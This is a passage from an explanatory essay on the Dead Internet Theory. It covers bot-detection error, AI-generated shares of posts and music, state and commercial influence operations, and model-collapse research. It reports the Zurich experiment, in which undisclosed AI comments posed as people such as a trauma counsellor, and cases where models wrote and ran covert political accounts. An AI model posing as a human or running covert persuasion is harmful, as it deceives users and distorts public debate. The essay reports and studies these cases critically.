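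Varol's team offered its software to other researchers as Botometer, and critics objected that it mistook many people for bots. In 2020 Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested it on five sets of accounts over three months. They found its scores imprecise, especially for accounts in German, and unstable over time. They concluded that most social scientists who used Botometer were unknowingly counting many people as bots and many bots as people.

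As with AI-text detectors, even a low false positive rate can inflate the estimated share of bots when few accounts are bots. If software catches 85% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people, it will flag 9% of accounts when 5% are bots.

Researchers can check flagged accounts by hand, but they need independent evidence of whether each account is a bot. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of earlier research, quotes a team that looked up the top 15 bots its software had found. The team counted 13 as correct because they had been suspended, quarantined or deleted. This doesn't prove that the 13 were bots, because Twitter also suspends accounts run by people, and people delete their own accounts.

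### Newer counts on X, Facebook, LinkedIn and Reddit

Twitter became X in 2023 and ended free access to its data that year, after which Botometer could no longer score new activity. The newest figures for X and Reddit cover posts rather than accounts. Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about 3% of Facebook's monthly users in early 2025, but its definition includes profiles that people run by hand as well as bots.

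Most of the recent studies of web pages used Pangram's detector. In April 2026 the company released a browser extension that checks posts for AI-generated text as a person scrolls past them. Some users agreed to share their results, and PPC Land describes the resulting sample of 1,002,627 posts, each at least 50 words long, from LinkedIn, X, Reddit, Medium and Substack. Pangram classed one in four posts of more than 250 words as AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. The share was 41% on LinkedIn and about 10% on Substack.

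Close to half of the long articles on X were AI-generated or AI-assisted, but most posts on X are much shorter, and many are too short to be included in the sample. On Reddit, people had written 98% of the replies, although AI text was far more common in the posts that start discussions. Users mostly talk to each other in replies, so the low share of AI replies is evidence against the idea that people on Reddit are largely talking to software. It is not conclusive, because a bot can copy a reply that a person wrote.

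Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that nobody had really studied "how much AI content people are actually seeing". The sample comes closer to measuring this than a count of everything published, but Pangram counted each post only once, so a post that one person scrolled past has the same weight as one that hundreds of people saw. People who install an AI detector may use social media differently from everyone else.

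Originality.ai, another company that sells a detector, published a higher figure for LinkedIn. According to PPC Land, the company classed 53.7% of 3,368 long posts from 2025 as "Likely AI". All 3,368 posts came from 99 influential profiles, which are a poor guide to what ordinary members write. In *Study of 8k Posts Suggests 40+% of Facebook Posts are AI-Generated*, the company found that 41% of long Facebook posts in November 2024 were probably AI-written. It examined 8,885 posts from six years. If it examined about the same number each month, the November figure comes from roughly 120 posts and has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

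Some reports credit the Media and Journalism Research Center with finding that AI had made 90% of about 40,000 posts on LinkedIn and Facebook, more than double the share Pangram reported for long LinkedIn posts. The sample could have come from ordinary users or a set of suspicious pages, and the count could have included every post that a model had touched up. Without those details, the figure is not a reliable estimate for either platform as a whole.

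None of these studies of posts gives a share of accounts, since people also post text that a model wrote for them.

### AI commenters on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, without telling anyone there. People in the forum state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta".

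*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's preliminary write-up, describes the procedure. Software removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. Language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content before a semi-automated account posted them. The software usually waited about 15 minutes before posting, and never less than 10.

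| Condition | What the models had to work with | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as another model guessed them from earlier posts | 18% |
| Community style | The post, and training on comments that had already earned deltas | 9% |
| Human comparison | Ordinary direct replies to posts | 3% |

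The AI comments therefore earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, whereas the human figure includes careless objections typed in a few seconds. But the personalised comments also did better than 98% of the forum's experts, meaning users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the others had disappeared by then. If people who had changed their minds were more or less likely than others to delete their posts, the percentages would be inaccurate.

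The researchers report that no user suggested AI had written the comments. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments over four months, or about 15 a day, which is not many for such a large forum. The experiment shows that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that Reddit has no hidden bots, but it does not measure how common they are.

Many people were angry when they learned about the experiment. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Nobody had consented to take part or to have a model guess their ethnicity and politics. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

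The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators disagreed, pointing out that OpenAI had run experiments with data from the same forum without involving unsuspecting users, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The university's ethics committee had told the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, 404 Media reports, but its advice was not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and the team decided not to publish its results.

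### Digg's two months

The relaunched Digg, where users share links and vote on them, opened to the public on 14 January 2026 and closed on 14 March, according to TechSpot. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, mainly blamed bots. In a statement quoted by Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails*, he wrote that spammers had noticed that Digg "still carried meaningful Google link authority". He said the company first encountered the problem within hours.

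Search engines treat a link from a well-known site as a sign that a page is worth finding. A spammer who posts a link on Digg may therefore raise a page in Google's search results even if no Digg user clicks on it. These bots were posting links for Google's crawler to find and had little need for human readers on Digg.

Chowdhry writes in *Digg*, a news report on the closure, that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used outside vendors as well as its own tools, but bots still manipulated posts, comments and votes. A new site is especially vulnerable because its links get few votes. Someone with 30 bots can put any link at the top of a site where a typical link gets 20 votes, but would have almost no effect on a site where popular links get 20,000.

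Bots were probably not the only reason Digg went offline. Daily Dot quotes the company as saying that it had not "found the right product-market fit yet", meaning that not enough people wanted what it offered. Mezzell also admitted to underestimating how attached people were to their existing communities. The statement in disassociated's *AI spam, the latter day internet, force digg.com offline for now* (2026) reads, "Network effects aren't just a moat, they're a wall." Digg had just laid off staff, so it had some reason to emphasise the bots. Calculating what share of its accounts were bots would also require the number of people who joined, not only the number of accounts banned.

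Even so, Digg is a good example of the displacement that the lean version of the theory predicts. The spammers had an ordinary commercial motive, and the people who had joined Digg lost the site.

### Moltbook and the people behind the agents

Moltbook's founder opened the site, which resembles Reddit, in late January 2026 as a social network for AI agents. It looked like a small, deliberate version of the internet that the theory describes. Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, and some had founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism. Outsiders have had to ask how many of the supposed agents are really people.

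Security researchers soon found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and people could post as if they were agents. Most registered agents did little or nothing. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports about 185,000 active agents in data covering more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

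Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify the agents that were acting on their own. The software behind most of them wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post, but a person can tell an agent to post at any time. To measure how irregular an agent's posting was, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4.2, 3.8 and 4 hours scores about 0.04. One that posts after gaps of 6 minutes, 6 minutes, 18 minutes and 15.5 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.7.

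Li could apply this to 9,838 agents with at least five posts. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence. The other 29.9% fell in between. Li also traced six themes that had attracted press attention, including consciousness and Crustafarianism, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

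The evidence for this method is mixed. Agents with irregular timing were no more likely than others to show other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language. Li relies mainly on what happened after a security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours. In the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li explains that agents with regular timing had to wait for their owners to log them in again. But Li also says that these agents came back strongly over the next few days because they needed no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the first explanation. An autonomous agent might also post irregularly because its owner keeps switching off the computer it runs on.

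*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that outsiders cannot tell whether a given agent is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one, because the site does not check. An account can also be both automated and directed by a person. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's data, nearly all of them on a single day. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Software must have posted those comments, but somebody presumably set it up to flood the site.

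Moltbook offers some clues about what a forum full of bots looks like. When one agent commented on another's post, the second agent reciprocated only about 1% of the time, whereas Li gives 20–30% as typical of human networks. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents hardly ever argued and that their votes carried little information. A forum with long arguments is therefore unlikely to consist of bots like these. But De Marzo and colleagues found that a few agents did most of the posting and a few posts got most of the attention, much as in human communities, so these patterns would not help distinguish bots from people. Agents designed to pass as human, like those in the Zurich experiment, might also argue as people do, which would make them harder to detect.

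### What people listen to, find and watch

Deezer, a French music streaming service, offers the clearest comparison between how much content machines produce and how much of it people choose. In January 2026 it received about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 39% of new uploads. The share had reached 44% by April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, and passed half for the first time in July, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026). The latest figure is nearly 90,000 tracks a day, more than half of uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of listening, according to the company's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

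Much of that listening is fake as well. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically because somebody uses bots to play a track repeatedly and collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, real people playing AI music account for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. AI generates most of the new tracks here, and bots account for most of the plays those tracks get, but people listen almost entirely to other music.

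Deezer's policy partly explains the gap. It labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so people mostly hear them by searching or following a link. Uploads are also all new, while listeners can choose from decades of older music, so AI would have a smaller share of listening than of uploads even if people liked new AI tracks as much as new human ones.

Other streaming services may expose people to more AI-generated music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey of streaming users in eight countries, 74% thought they had none. Many people therefore listen to AI-generated music without knowing it, but having one such track doesn't mean they hear much of it. If each new subscriber had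 500 songs, and each song had a 0.17% chance of being AI-generated, about 57% would have at least one AI-generated track.

Search results show a smaller gap. In October 2025 Graphite, which had estimated that AI was writing about half of new articles, published a separate study that classed 14% of the articles in Google's results as AI-generated. If the supply was evenly split, an AI-generated article was about a sixth as likely to appear as a human one. However, search results include articles from before ChatGPT, which lowers the AI share regardless of how Google ranks articles. People also click mostly on the first few links, so an article can appear in the results without being read.

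YouTube's feed can show people AI-generated videos they never searched for. In 2025, Kapwing, a video-editing software company, opened a new account and classed 104 (21%) of the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, in its feed as AI-generated. It also examined 15,000 of the world's most popular channels and found that 278 of them (under 2%) published only AI slop. Those channels had a total of 63 billion views.

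YouTube has no viewing history for a new account, so it has to guess what will hold the owner's attention. Somebody who has watched gardening videos for ten years may see far fewer AI-generated videos than a new user does. The experiment also used only one account, and another might have received a different mixture. But it does show that the small audience for AI music on Deezer is not inevitable. Deezer's software avoids recommending AI-generated material, while YouTube's recommended it to a new user, much as Facebook's feed had spread Shrimp Jesus.

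### The records that would settle both questions

A platform could settle how many of its accounts are automated by checking a random sample of everyone who used it in a given month, including people who never post. Independent reviewers would need to see each account's network addresses, devices and login times, and whether its posts came from an ordinary app or from a program. They could publish a separate figure for accounts that are only partly automated.

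To measure what people see, reviewers would sample views instead of posts. Platforms keep a record each time a post appears on somebody's screen. Suppose reviewers drew 10,000 of these records at random, leaving out views by bots, and found that machines had made the post in 800 of them. The machine-made share of what people saw would be 8%, give or take about half a percentage point. Popular posts would automatically count for more, because a post with a million views is a million times as likely to be drawn as a post with one. Reviewers could repeat this each year to see whether the machine-made share was growing.

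Outsiders can't do this because the records belong to the companies. There are good reasons to keep the records private. They reveal what identifiable people read and watch, and publishing how a platform catches bots would help spammers avoid detection. Platforms also have a commercial reason for secrecy, because advertisers pay to reach people and could argue for paying less if the bot share were high.

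Since October 2025, approved researchers studying certain risks to society in the EU have been able to use the EU's Digital Services Act to request unpublished data from very large platforms. Researchers have struggled to get even public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to it.

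## Whether governments or companies coordinate it

A platform's records could show how many of its accounts are automated, but login records do not always reveal who is paying for them. That matters for the conspiracy version of the theory, in which one actor, or a few working together, secretly runs most online activity. Proof that many governments and firms run fake accounts would not establish this, since they might be unconnected or even enemies.

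### What one operator would leave behind

Investigators usually find a network of fake accounts by looking for details the accounts share, such as a network address, a phone number, a block of text or the minute they post. If one operator ran most accounts, these overlaps should turn up among seemingly unrelated accounts, on every subject and in many languages.

Without secret AI, the operator would also have needed people to run the accounts by hand in 2016. If one employee could run 20 convincing accounts, 100 million accounts would have required five million employees.

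Some of those employees would probably talk. Suppose each of *N* insiders has a probability *p* of exposing the operation in any one year, independently of the others. The chance that the secret lasts *t* years is then (1 − *p*) raised to the power *Nt*. If *p* is one in 1,000, a group of 20 insiders has an 82% chance of keeping the secret for ten years, while a group of 1,000 has a chance of about one in 22,000. Real insiders may know only a small part of what they are working on, so a carefully divided operation could stay secret longer. But the formula shows why small operations are much easier to hide than one that runs most of the internet.

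### Russia, China and the United States

The best-known operation belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans online. They did much of the work by hand, so many of the agency's accounts were sockpuppets, not bots. Facebook told the US Congress in 2017 that the agency's posts might have reached 126 million people over about two years, and that the posts made up roughly one in 23,000 items in users' feeds.

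The agency's share of Twitter was small too. Reason (2023) describes a study by Eady and colleagues in Nature Communications that identified 786,634 posts by foreign influence accounts between April and November 2016, the vast majority of them linked to the agency. Twitter users were posting around 500 million tweets a day, so this was roughly one tweet in 150,000. The study found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that people saw far more posts from American news media and politicians than from these accounts. It found no evidence of a meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or votes. The agency may still have had effects that a survey of Twitter users would miss, but it was one campaign, far outnumbered by real people arguing about the election.

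Russia has also used bots at home. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail use of bots to quash Russian opposition* describes a study by Stukal and colleagues, who collected more than a million tweets from 1,516 pro-government bots. The bots reacted more strongly to online opposition activity than to street protests, which suggests their operators were trying to drown out particular conversations.

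The largest documented number of fabricated posts comes from China. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts analysed leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. The emails contained more than 43,000 posts that people had written for the government while posing as ordinary citizens. The researchers used these to estimate that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year nationwide. The writers of these posts were mostly government employees, and they usually praised the country or changed the subject instead of arguing with critics.

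This is close to what IlluminatiPirate described, a government secretly manufacturing a crowd, but the crowd was made up of civil servants and worked in one country. Its posts were also a small part of Chinese social media. King and colleagues put the total on commercial sites at about 80 billion posts a year. Slightly less than half of the fabricated posts, some 212 million, went to those sites, or about one in every 380 posts there. The rest appeared on government websites, where they would have been much harder to avoid. The national figure for fabricated posts is extrapolated from a single district, so it could be much too high or too low.

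IlluminatiPirate accused the US government in particular, and it has also run fake accounts. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by the network-analysis firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for promoting American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. The Twitter data covered 146 accounts and almost 300,000 tweets over about ten years. The tweets averaged about half a like each, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Meta later said people associated with the US military were behind the network it had removed.

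A Reuters investigation by Bing and Schectman (2024), *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*, identified at least 300 more accounts on X. Former military officials said the campaign aimed to make people in the Philippines distrust China's COVID-19 vaccine. It ran from 2020 into 2021. An operation that discourages vaccination during a pandemic could do serious harm even if it produces a small share of posts and few people see them.

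Believers can also point to a case in which a platform helped the US military. Fang (2022) reported in The Intercept that in 2017 an official at US Central Command sent Twitter a list of 52 Arabic-language accounts and asked for special treatment, and Twitter gave them a status that protected them from its spam filters. Twitter therefore knowingly protected government accounts, some of which later hid their connection with the military. A larger plot would need this kind of cooperation. But the list had only 52 accounts, and Twitter eventually removed a network of this kind and gave the data to outside researchers.

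These governments were also working against each other. The Pentagon's campaign attacked a Chinese product, and Russia's agency tried to inflame American politics. A single plot would have to include all of them, or be run by some larger group that left no comparable evidence.

### Operations that use language models

Language models reduce the need for staff. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert operations from using its models. Two came from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one from a commercial firm in Israel. They used the models to write comments in several languages, invent names and biographies for accounts, and fix code. One accidentally posted a message in which the model refused to play its assigned character. OpenAI rated the operations on a six-point scale of impact, and none scored above 2, which means they had posted on several platforms without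 spreading into real communities.

Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025) describes a later case in which the model had a larger role. A commercial service used Claude to run more than 100 political accounts on X and Facebook, both to write posts and to determine when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts served several clients with different political aims and interacted with tens of thousands of real users. None of their posts went viral, but the operator seemed to want steady contact with people more than a large audience.

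AI companies can see how customers use models on the companies' servers, but an operator can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so these reports probably miss the more careful operators. Models have also improved a great deal since both reports. The Anthropic case suggests that cheap automation could let one small firm offer several clients a service that once took an office full of people. That makes it easier for many separate operators to enter the business, but it doesn't give any of them control over the others.

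### Floodify's 65,000 accounts

Marketing firms come closer than governments to the purpose IlluminatiPirate had in mind, which was to "manufacture consumers". In a 2026 Vulture interview, summarised in Blaze Media's *'Everything on the internet is fake'*, Joe Lim said that Floodify, a company he ran, had controlled 65,000 dummy accounts at its peak. Clients paid Lim to make their material look popular, and he said they included all the major record labels. He claimed to have got 40 million views for an artist with 100,000 followers.

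In such campaigns, a network of editors often cuts a song or a film into short clips. Ordinary-looking accounts then post the clips, so that a person scrolling through a feed seems to come across the same song by chance several times a day. Chaotic Good Projects, another promotion agency, calls this "trend simulation". Its co-founder Jesse Coren told Billboard that the company also tries to control the discussion, because the first comment people see "becomes their opinion, even when they haven't heard the whole album".

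Blaze Media presents all this as support for the Dead Internet Theory, and it partly is, since people who suspect that a sudden craze was paid for will sometimes be right. Lim also said that 90% of online content is advertising, but he offered no count, and somebody who spent years producing disguised advertising may well overestimate how common it is. The companies' claims about their influence are also sales material. The 40 million views could include bots, and a view does not show that anyone liked the song.

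Floodify ended because Lim accidentally posted the same video to 7,000 accounts, all of which he says the platforms banned. Identical posts are among the easiest signs of coordination to detect, and an operator with most of the internet's accounts would have to avoid this mistake every day for years. Floodify also had competitors. Labels promoting different singers are all trying to manufacture consumers, but each wants those consumers to buy its own singer's records.

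### The Yandex strikes of October 2026

If a single organisation ran a large share of the bots on social media, destroying its servers should stop those bots from posting. In October 2026 many people believed they had seen this happen. Ukrainian drones hit a data centre in the Russian town of Sasovo on 8 October, another in the Kaluga region on 9 October and a third in Vladimir on 11 October. All three belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's best-known search engine and rents computing power to other companies.

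Automated traffic from Yandex's network fell to about 0.4% of its recent peak, according to Allnutt (2026) in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*. A Cloudflare chart of the drop spread widely, and social media users reported fewer posts supporting Donald Trump, Reform UK and the German far-right party AfD. On 12 October, Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy told a conference in Warsaw that it had become "a little easier to breathe" on many platforms because there were fewer bots. *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections.

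The chart showed requests to websites from Yandex's own network that Cloudflare had classed as automated, not activity by social bots. Most of these requests came from the crawlers that index pages for Yandex's search engine. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, points out that the traffic that fell almost to zero on 11 October came from "verified" bots, whose operators identify themselves openly, which a covert propagandist would have little reason to do. If a crawler makes a million requests a day and a troll farm on the same network makes 500 posts, stopping the crawler cuts the network's automated traffic by 99.95% even though the trolls post as much as before.

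A second chart seemed to connect the strikes with the AfD, showing falls of 30% and 56% in "daily activity". Romanyshyn (2026), in *Удари по дата-центрах Яндексу*, an article for the Ukrainian site Texty, traced it to a German Threads user who had posted it on 11 October. The chart gave no source and did not mention bots or the AfD. It dated the 56% fall to 13 October or later, at least two days after the chart was posted. Asked for a source, the user linked to a post with the Cloudflare chart. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared the image with the words "if confirmed", and his post got more than three million views.

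None of this rules out a real effect. Romanyshyn notes that an operator could have run its posting software on Yandex's servers, written text with YandexGPT or registered accounts with Yandex email addresses. Testing that requires counts of posts by suspected accounts, which several groups had.

LetsData, a Ukrainian company that monitors disinformation, found no change in the weekly rhythm of the networks it follows (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One network, which had previously spread fake versions of the German newspaper Die Welt, was now promoting a fake Ukrainian news site. If other networks changed their targets in the same way, Germans could have seen less of them while total activity stayed the same. Maldita.es' *Preguntas y respuestas de la caída de los servidores Yandex* (2026) also reports that several experts who monitor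 Russian campaigns had seen no unusual fall.

Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, got a different result. It followed 5,201 Facebook and Telegram accounts that showed signs of inauthentic behaviour and posted about 26 topics in Ukrainian public debate. *Los bots rusos caen un 84 % tras ataques a Yandex* (Luis A., 2026) gives the daily counts.

| Date | Yandex data centres | Posts by the suspicious accounts |
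|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Working normally | 4,032 |
| 8 October | Sasovo stops | 660 |
| 9 October | Kaluga partly damaged | 2,231 |
| 10 October | No new strike | 4,585 |
| 11 October | Vladimir stops | 4,711 |
| 12 October | No new strike | 2,704 |

The 84% fall on 8 October is striking, and the number of active accounts fell almost as much, from 1,526 to 258. But the accounts posted most on 11 October, the day Vladimir stopped, and the second fall came a day later. The study also covered only one week, too short to show how much the numbers normally vary, and nobody has established that the accounts ran on Yandex's servers. A data collection fault could also have caused the first fall. Counting posts by ordinary accounts on the same days would help test this, because a fault would probably reduce those counts too.

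In November another Ukrainian group, CAT-UA, reported that pro-Kremlin messages fell on 8 and 11 October on three of the five topics it tracked. *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026) calls these falls indirect signs of a partial dip. CAT-UA's results agree with the Center's for 8 October but not for 11 October, when the Center's count was highest. The two groups tracked different material, so both could be right. The falls could also be a coincidence. If messages on each topic were as likely to fall as to rise on any given day, at least three of the five would fall on both dates about one time in ten. This calculation ignores the size of the falls, and unusually deep ones would be stronger evidence of a dip.

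Cloudflare re-examined its data in *Yandex outage* (2026) and concluded that malicious bots had moved to other networks. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches after Ukraine strikes Yandex* names two of the new hosts, Radist and Selectel. 24 Канал's *На людей плевать* reported that traffic from Russian addresses to social media fell by only 0.6%, and that bot actions such as posts, comments and likes fell by 5.7% on one platform. It took the quick recovery as a sign that Russia restored its propaganda before its public services. A simpler explanation is that a customer can rent a server elsewhere within hours, while Yandex had to repair buildings.

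The strikes may therefore have briefly interrupted some Russian accounts, most likely on 8 October. Even on the Center's busiest day, only 1,976 accounts were active, and they posted an average of 2.4 times each. The sudden change that people felt on social media was much larger than any of these counts, and many of them had already seen the chart.

### Access to the data

The argument over Yandex lasted for weeks because the platforms did not publish records that could have settled much of it. On 12 October, America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a page that tracked the claim, listed the evidence that would change its assessment. This included a platform's report of a decline in a named operation, or counts of posts by known accounts, checked against normal weekly swings. The Center published counts three days later but did not check them against those swings.

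Renée DiResta, who has studied AI-generated images on Facebook, argues in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026) that shrinking access to data has made the claim harder to check. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls that platforms often used to give independent researchers data from the networks they removed. The 2022 study of the American accounts depended on such data. Researchers have since lost Twitter's free data and CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta closed in August 2024.

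Holnburger writes that the EU's procedure for requesting platform data suits planned projects and is often slow, and that platforms frequently refuse requests. A researcher who applied on 9 October to find out what had happened to Russian accounts the day before would not have had an answer that week. This secrecy makes a plot harder to rule out and also makes a false story about bots more believable.

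### Operations that nobody has found

Believers can reply that this section only describes operations that were exposed. Investigators found Floodify's accounts after a blunder and China's posts after a leak, so more careful operators may be running far larger networks. This is a fair objection to treating the known operations as the total. Meta estimates that about 3% of Facebook's three billion monthly users are fake, or roughly 90 million accounts. That is nearly 1,400 times as many as Floodify had, and nobody has publicly identified who runs most of them.

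But the objection is much stronger for many small operations than for one large one. Suppose a single operator ran 60% of a platform's accounts, and investigators could recognise only one in 100 of that operator's accounts. If they examined 1,000 of the platform's accounts at random, they would have a 99.8% chance of recognising at least one of the operator's. The same sample would almost certainly miss an operator with 1,000 accounts on a platform of 500 million. Undiscovered operations are therefore likely to be small or unusually well disguised.

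Investigators could estimate how many fake networks they have missed by adapting a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two teams independently found 100 networks each and 50 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 100 × 100 ÷ 50, or 200. If only two appeared on both, it would be 5,000. The estimate would probably be too low, because clumsy networks are easier for both teams to find. Platforms and outside investigators would have to share their lists.

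## How the theory relates to worries about LLM-generated content

Many people who mention the Dead Internet Theory now worry less about hidden operators than about what language models are doing to the internet. They fear that models will get worse by training on each other's output, that nobody can tell who is human, that coordinated AI accounts will sway public opinion, or that machine-written posts will spoil communities and archives. All of this could happen without a conspiracy, and without machines outnumbering people online.

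### Models that learn from other models

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, so later models will learn partly from pages that earlier models generated. This can make the later models' output less accurate or less varied, a problem called "model collapse".

Rare things are the first to disappear. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, gets no 2s, and makes a new die weighted to match those rolls. The new die can never land on 2, and neither can any die modelled on it.

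Text works in a similar way. Suppose a fact appears in one of a million sentences, and a model that has learned exactly how often each sentence appears writes a million new ones. The chance that none of the new sentences contains the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If each new model learns only from the previous model's sentences, about 73% of such facts will be gone after five generations. Real models lose more because they also learn imperfectly.

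In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested what happens when language models are trained on text generated by earlier models. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, and trained the next model on those continuations, repeating the process for several generations. When later models were trained on none of the original articles, they became worse at predicting real text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles each time, performance fell only slightly.

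The harsher version of this experiment discards all the old text after each generation, but old text remains on the web when a new model comes out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding the old text with keeping it. They trained a series of small models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous set, the error on test stories rose from one generation to the next. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell.

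They also proved mathematically why this can happen in a simpler kind of model. If new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the total after ten generations is ten times the error after one. If equal batches accumulate instead, the newest batch is only 1/*i* of the data at generation *i* and adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first. The total is then at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first generation's error, a sum that stays below 1.65 however many generations follow.

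After ten generations of this kind, only a tenth of the data are original, so a training set can be 90% machine-made without errors growing out of control. Conversely, even if people wrote 99% of the web, a developer could cause a collapse by training each model only on the previous one's output.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so this experiment shows the value of keeping the original data but not the value of human authorship. The team also trained image models on photographs of real faces. The error in these models rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

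*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can avoid runaway error and still do worse than one trained only on real data. Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. A model whose error rises by 30% and then stays there has collapsed under a definition that counts any increase, but not under one that requires the error to grow without limit.

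Schaeffer and colleagues do not expect a catastrophe, because developers keep old data and filter new data. In the simplest mathematical model, which works like the repeated die, the time before only one outcome remains is proportional to the amount of data. They calculate that with as much text as the web contains, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse. They do expect some rare material to disappear, which could particularly affect minority groups. Two of the four authors also worked on the 2024 experiment, so their assessment of it is not independent. They quote other researchers who argue that collapse generally persists unless the share of synthetic data shrinks almost to zero.

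Newer experiments suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. When a third of the text was web pages rephrased by a model and the rest was ordinary web text, large training runs reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than with web text alone. Textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch was less useful. A mixture with two-thirds of it did worse than ordinary web text, although a mixture with one-third eventually did better. The study covered only one generation of training, so it didn't test what would happen if developers repeated the process.

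In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained language models on text generated by earlier ones for ten generations. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without filtering, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Discarding a random 30% of the text each time did not prevent the decline. The structure was sustained when they kept the best 70%, as judged by another model on tasks such as whether a reader could answer questions from the passage. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments where training on checked synthetic data worked better than training on the full set of human-written data.

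*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reports that a model can also learn entirely from synthetic text without collapsing, provided the text comes from a model with stable sources of its own. The danger comes from chains of models that no longer draw on any stable source, even indirectly.

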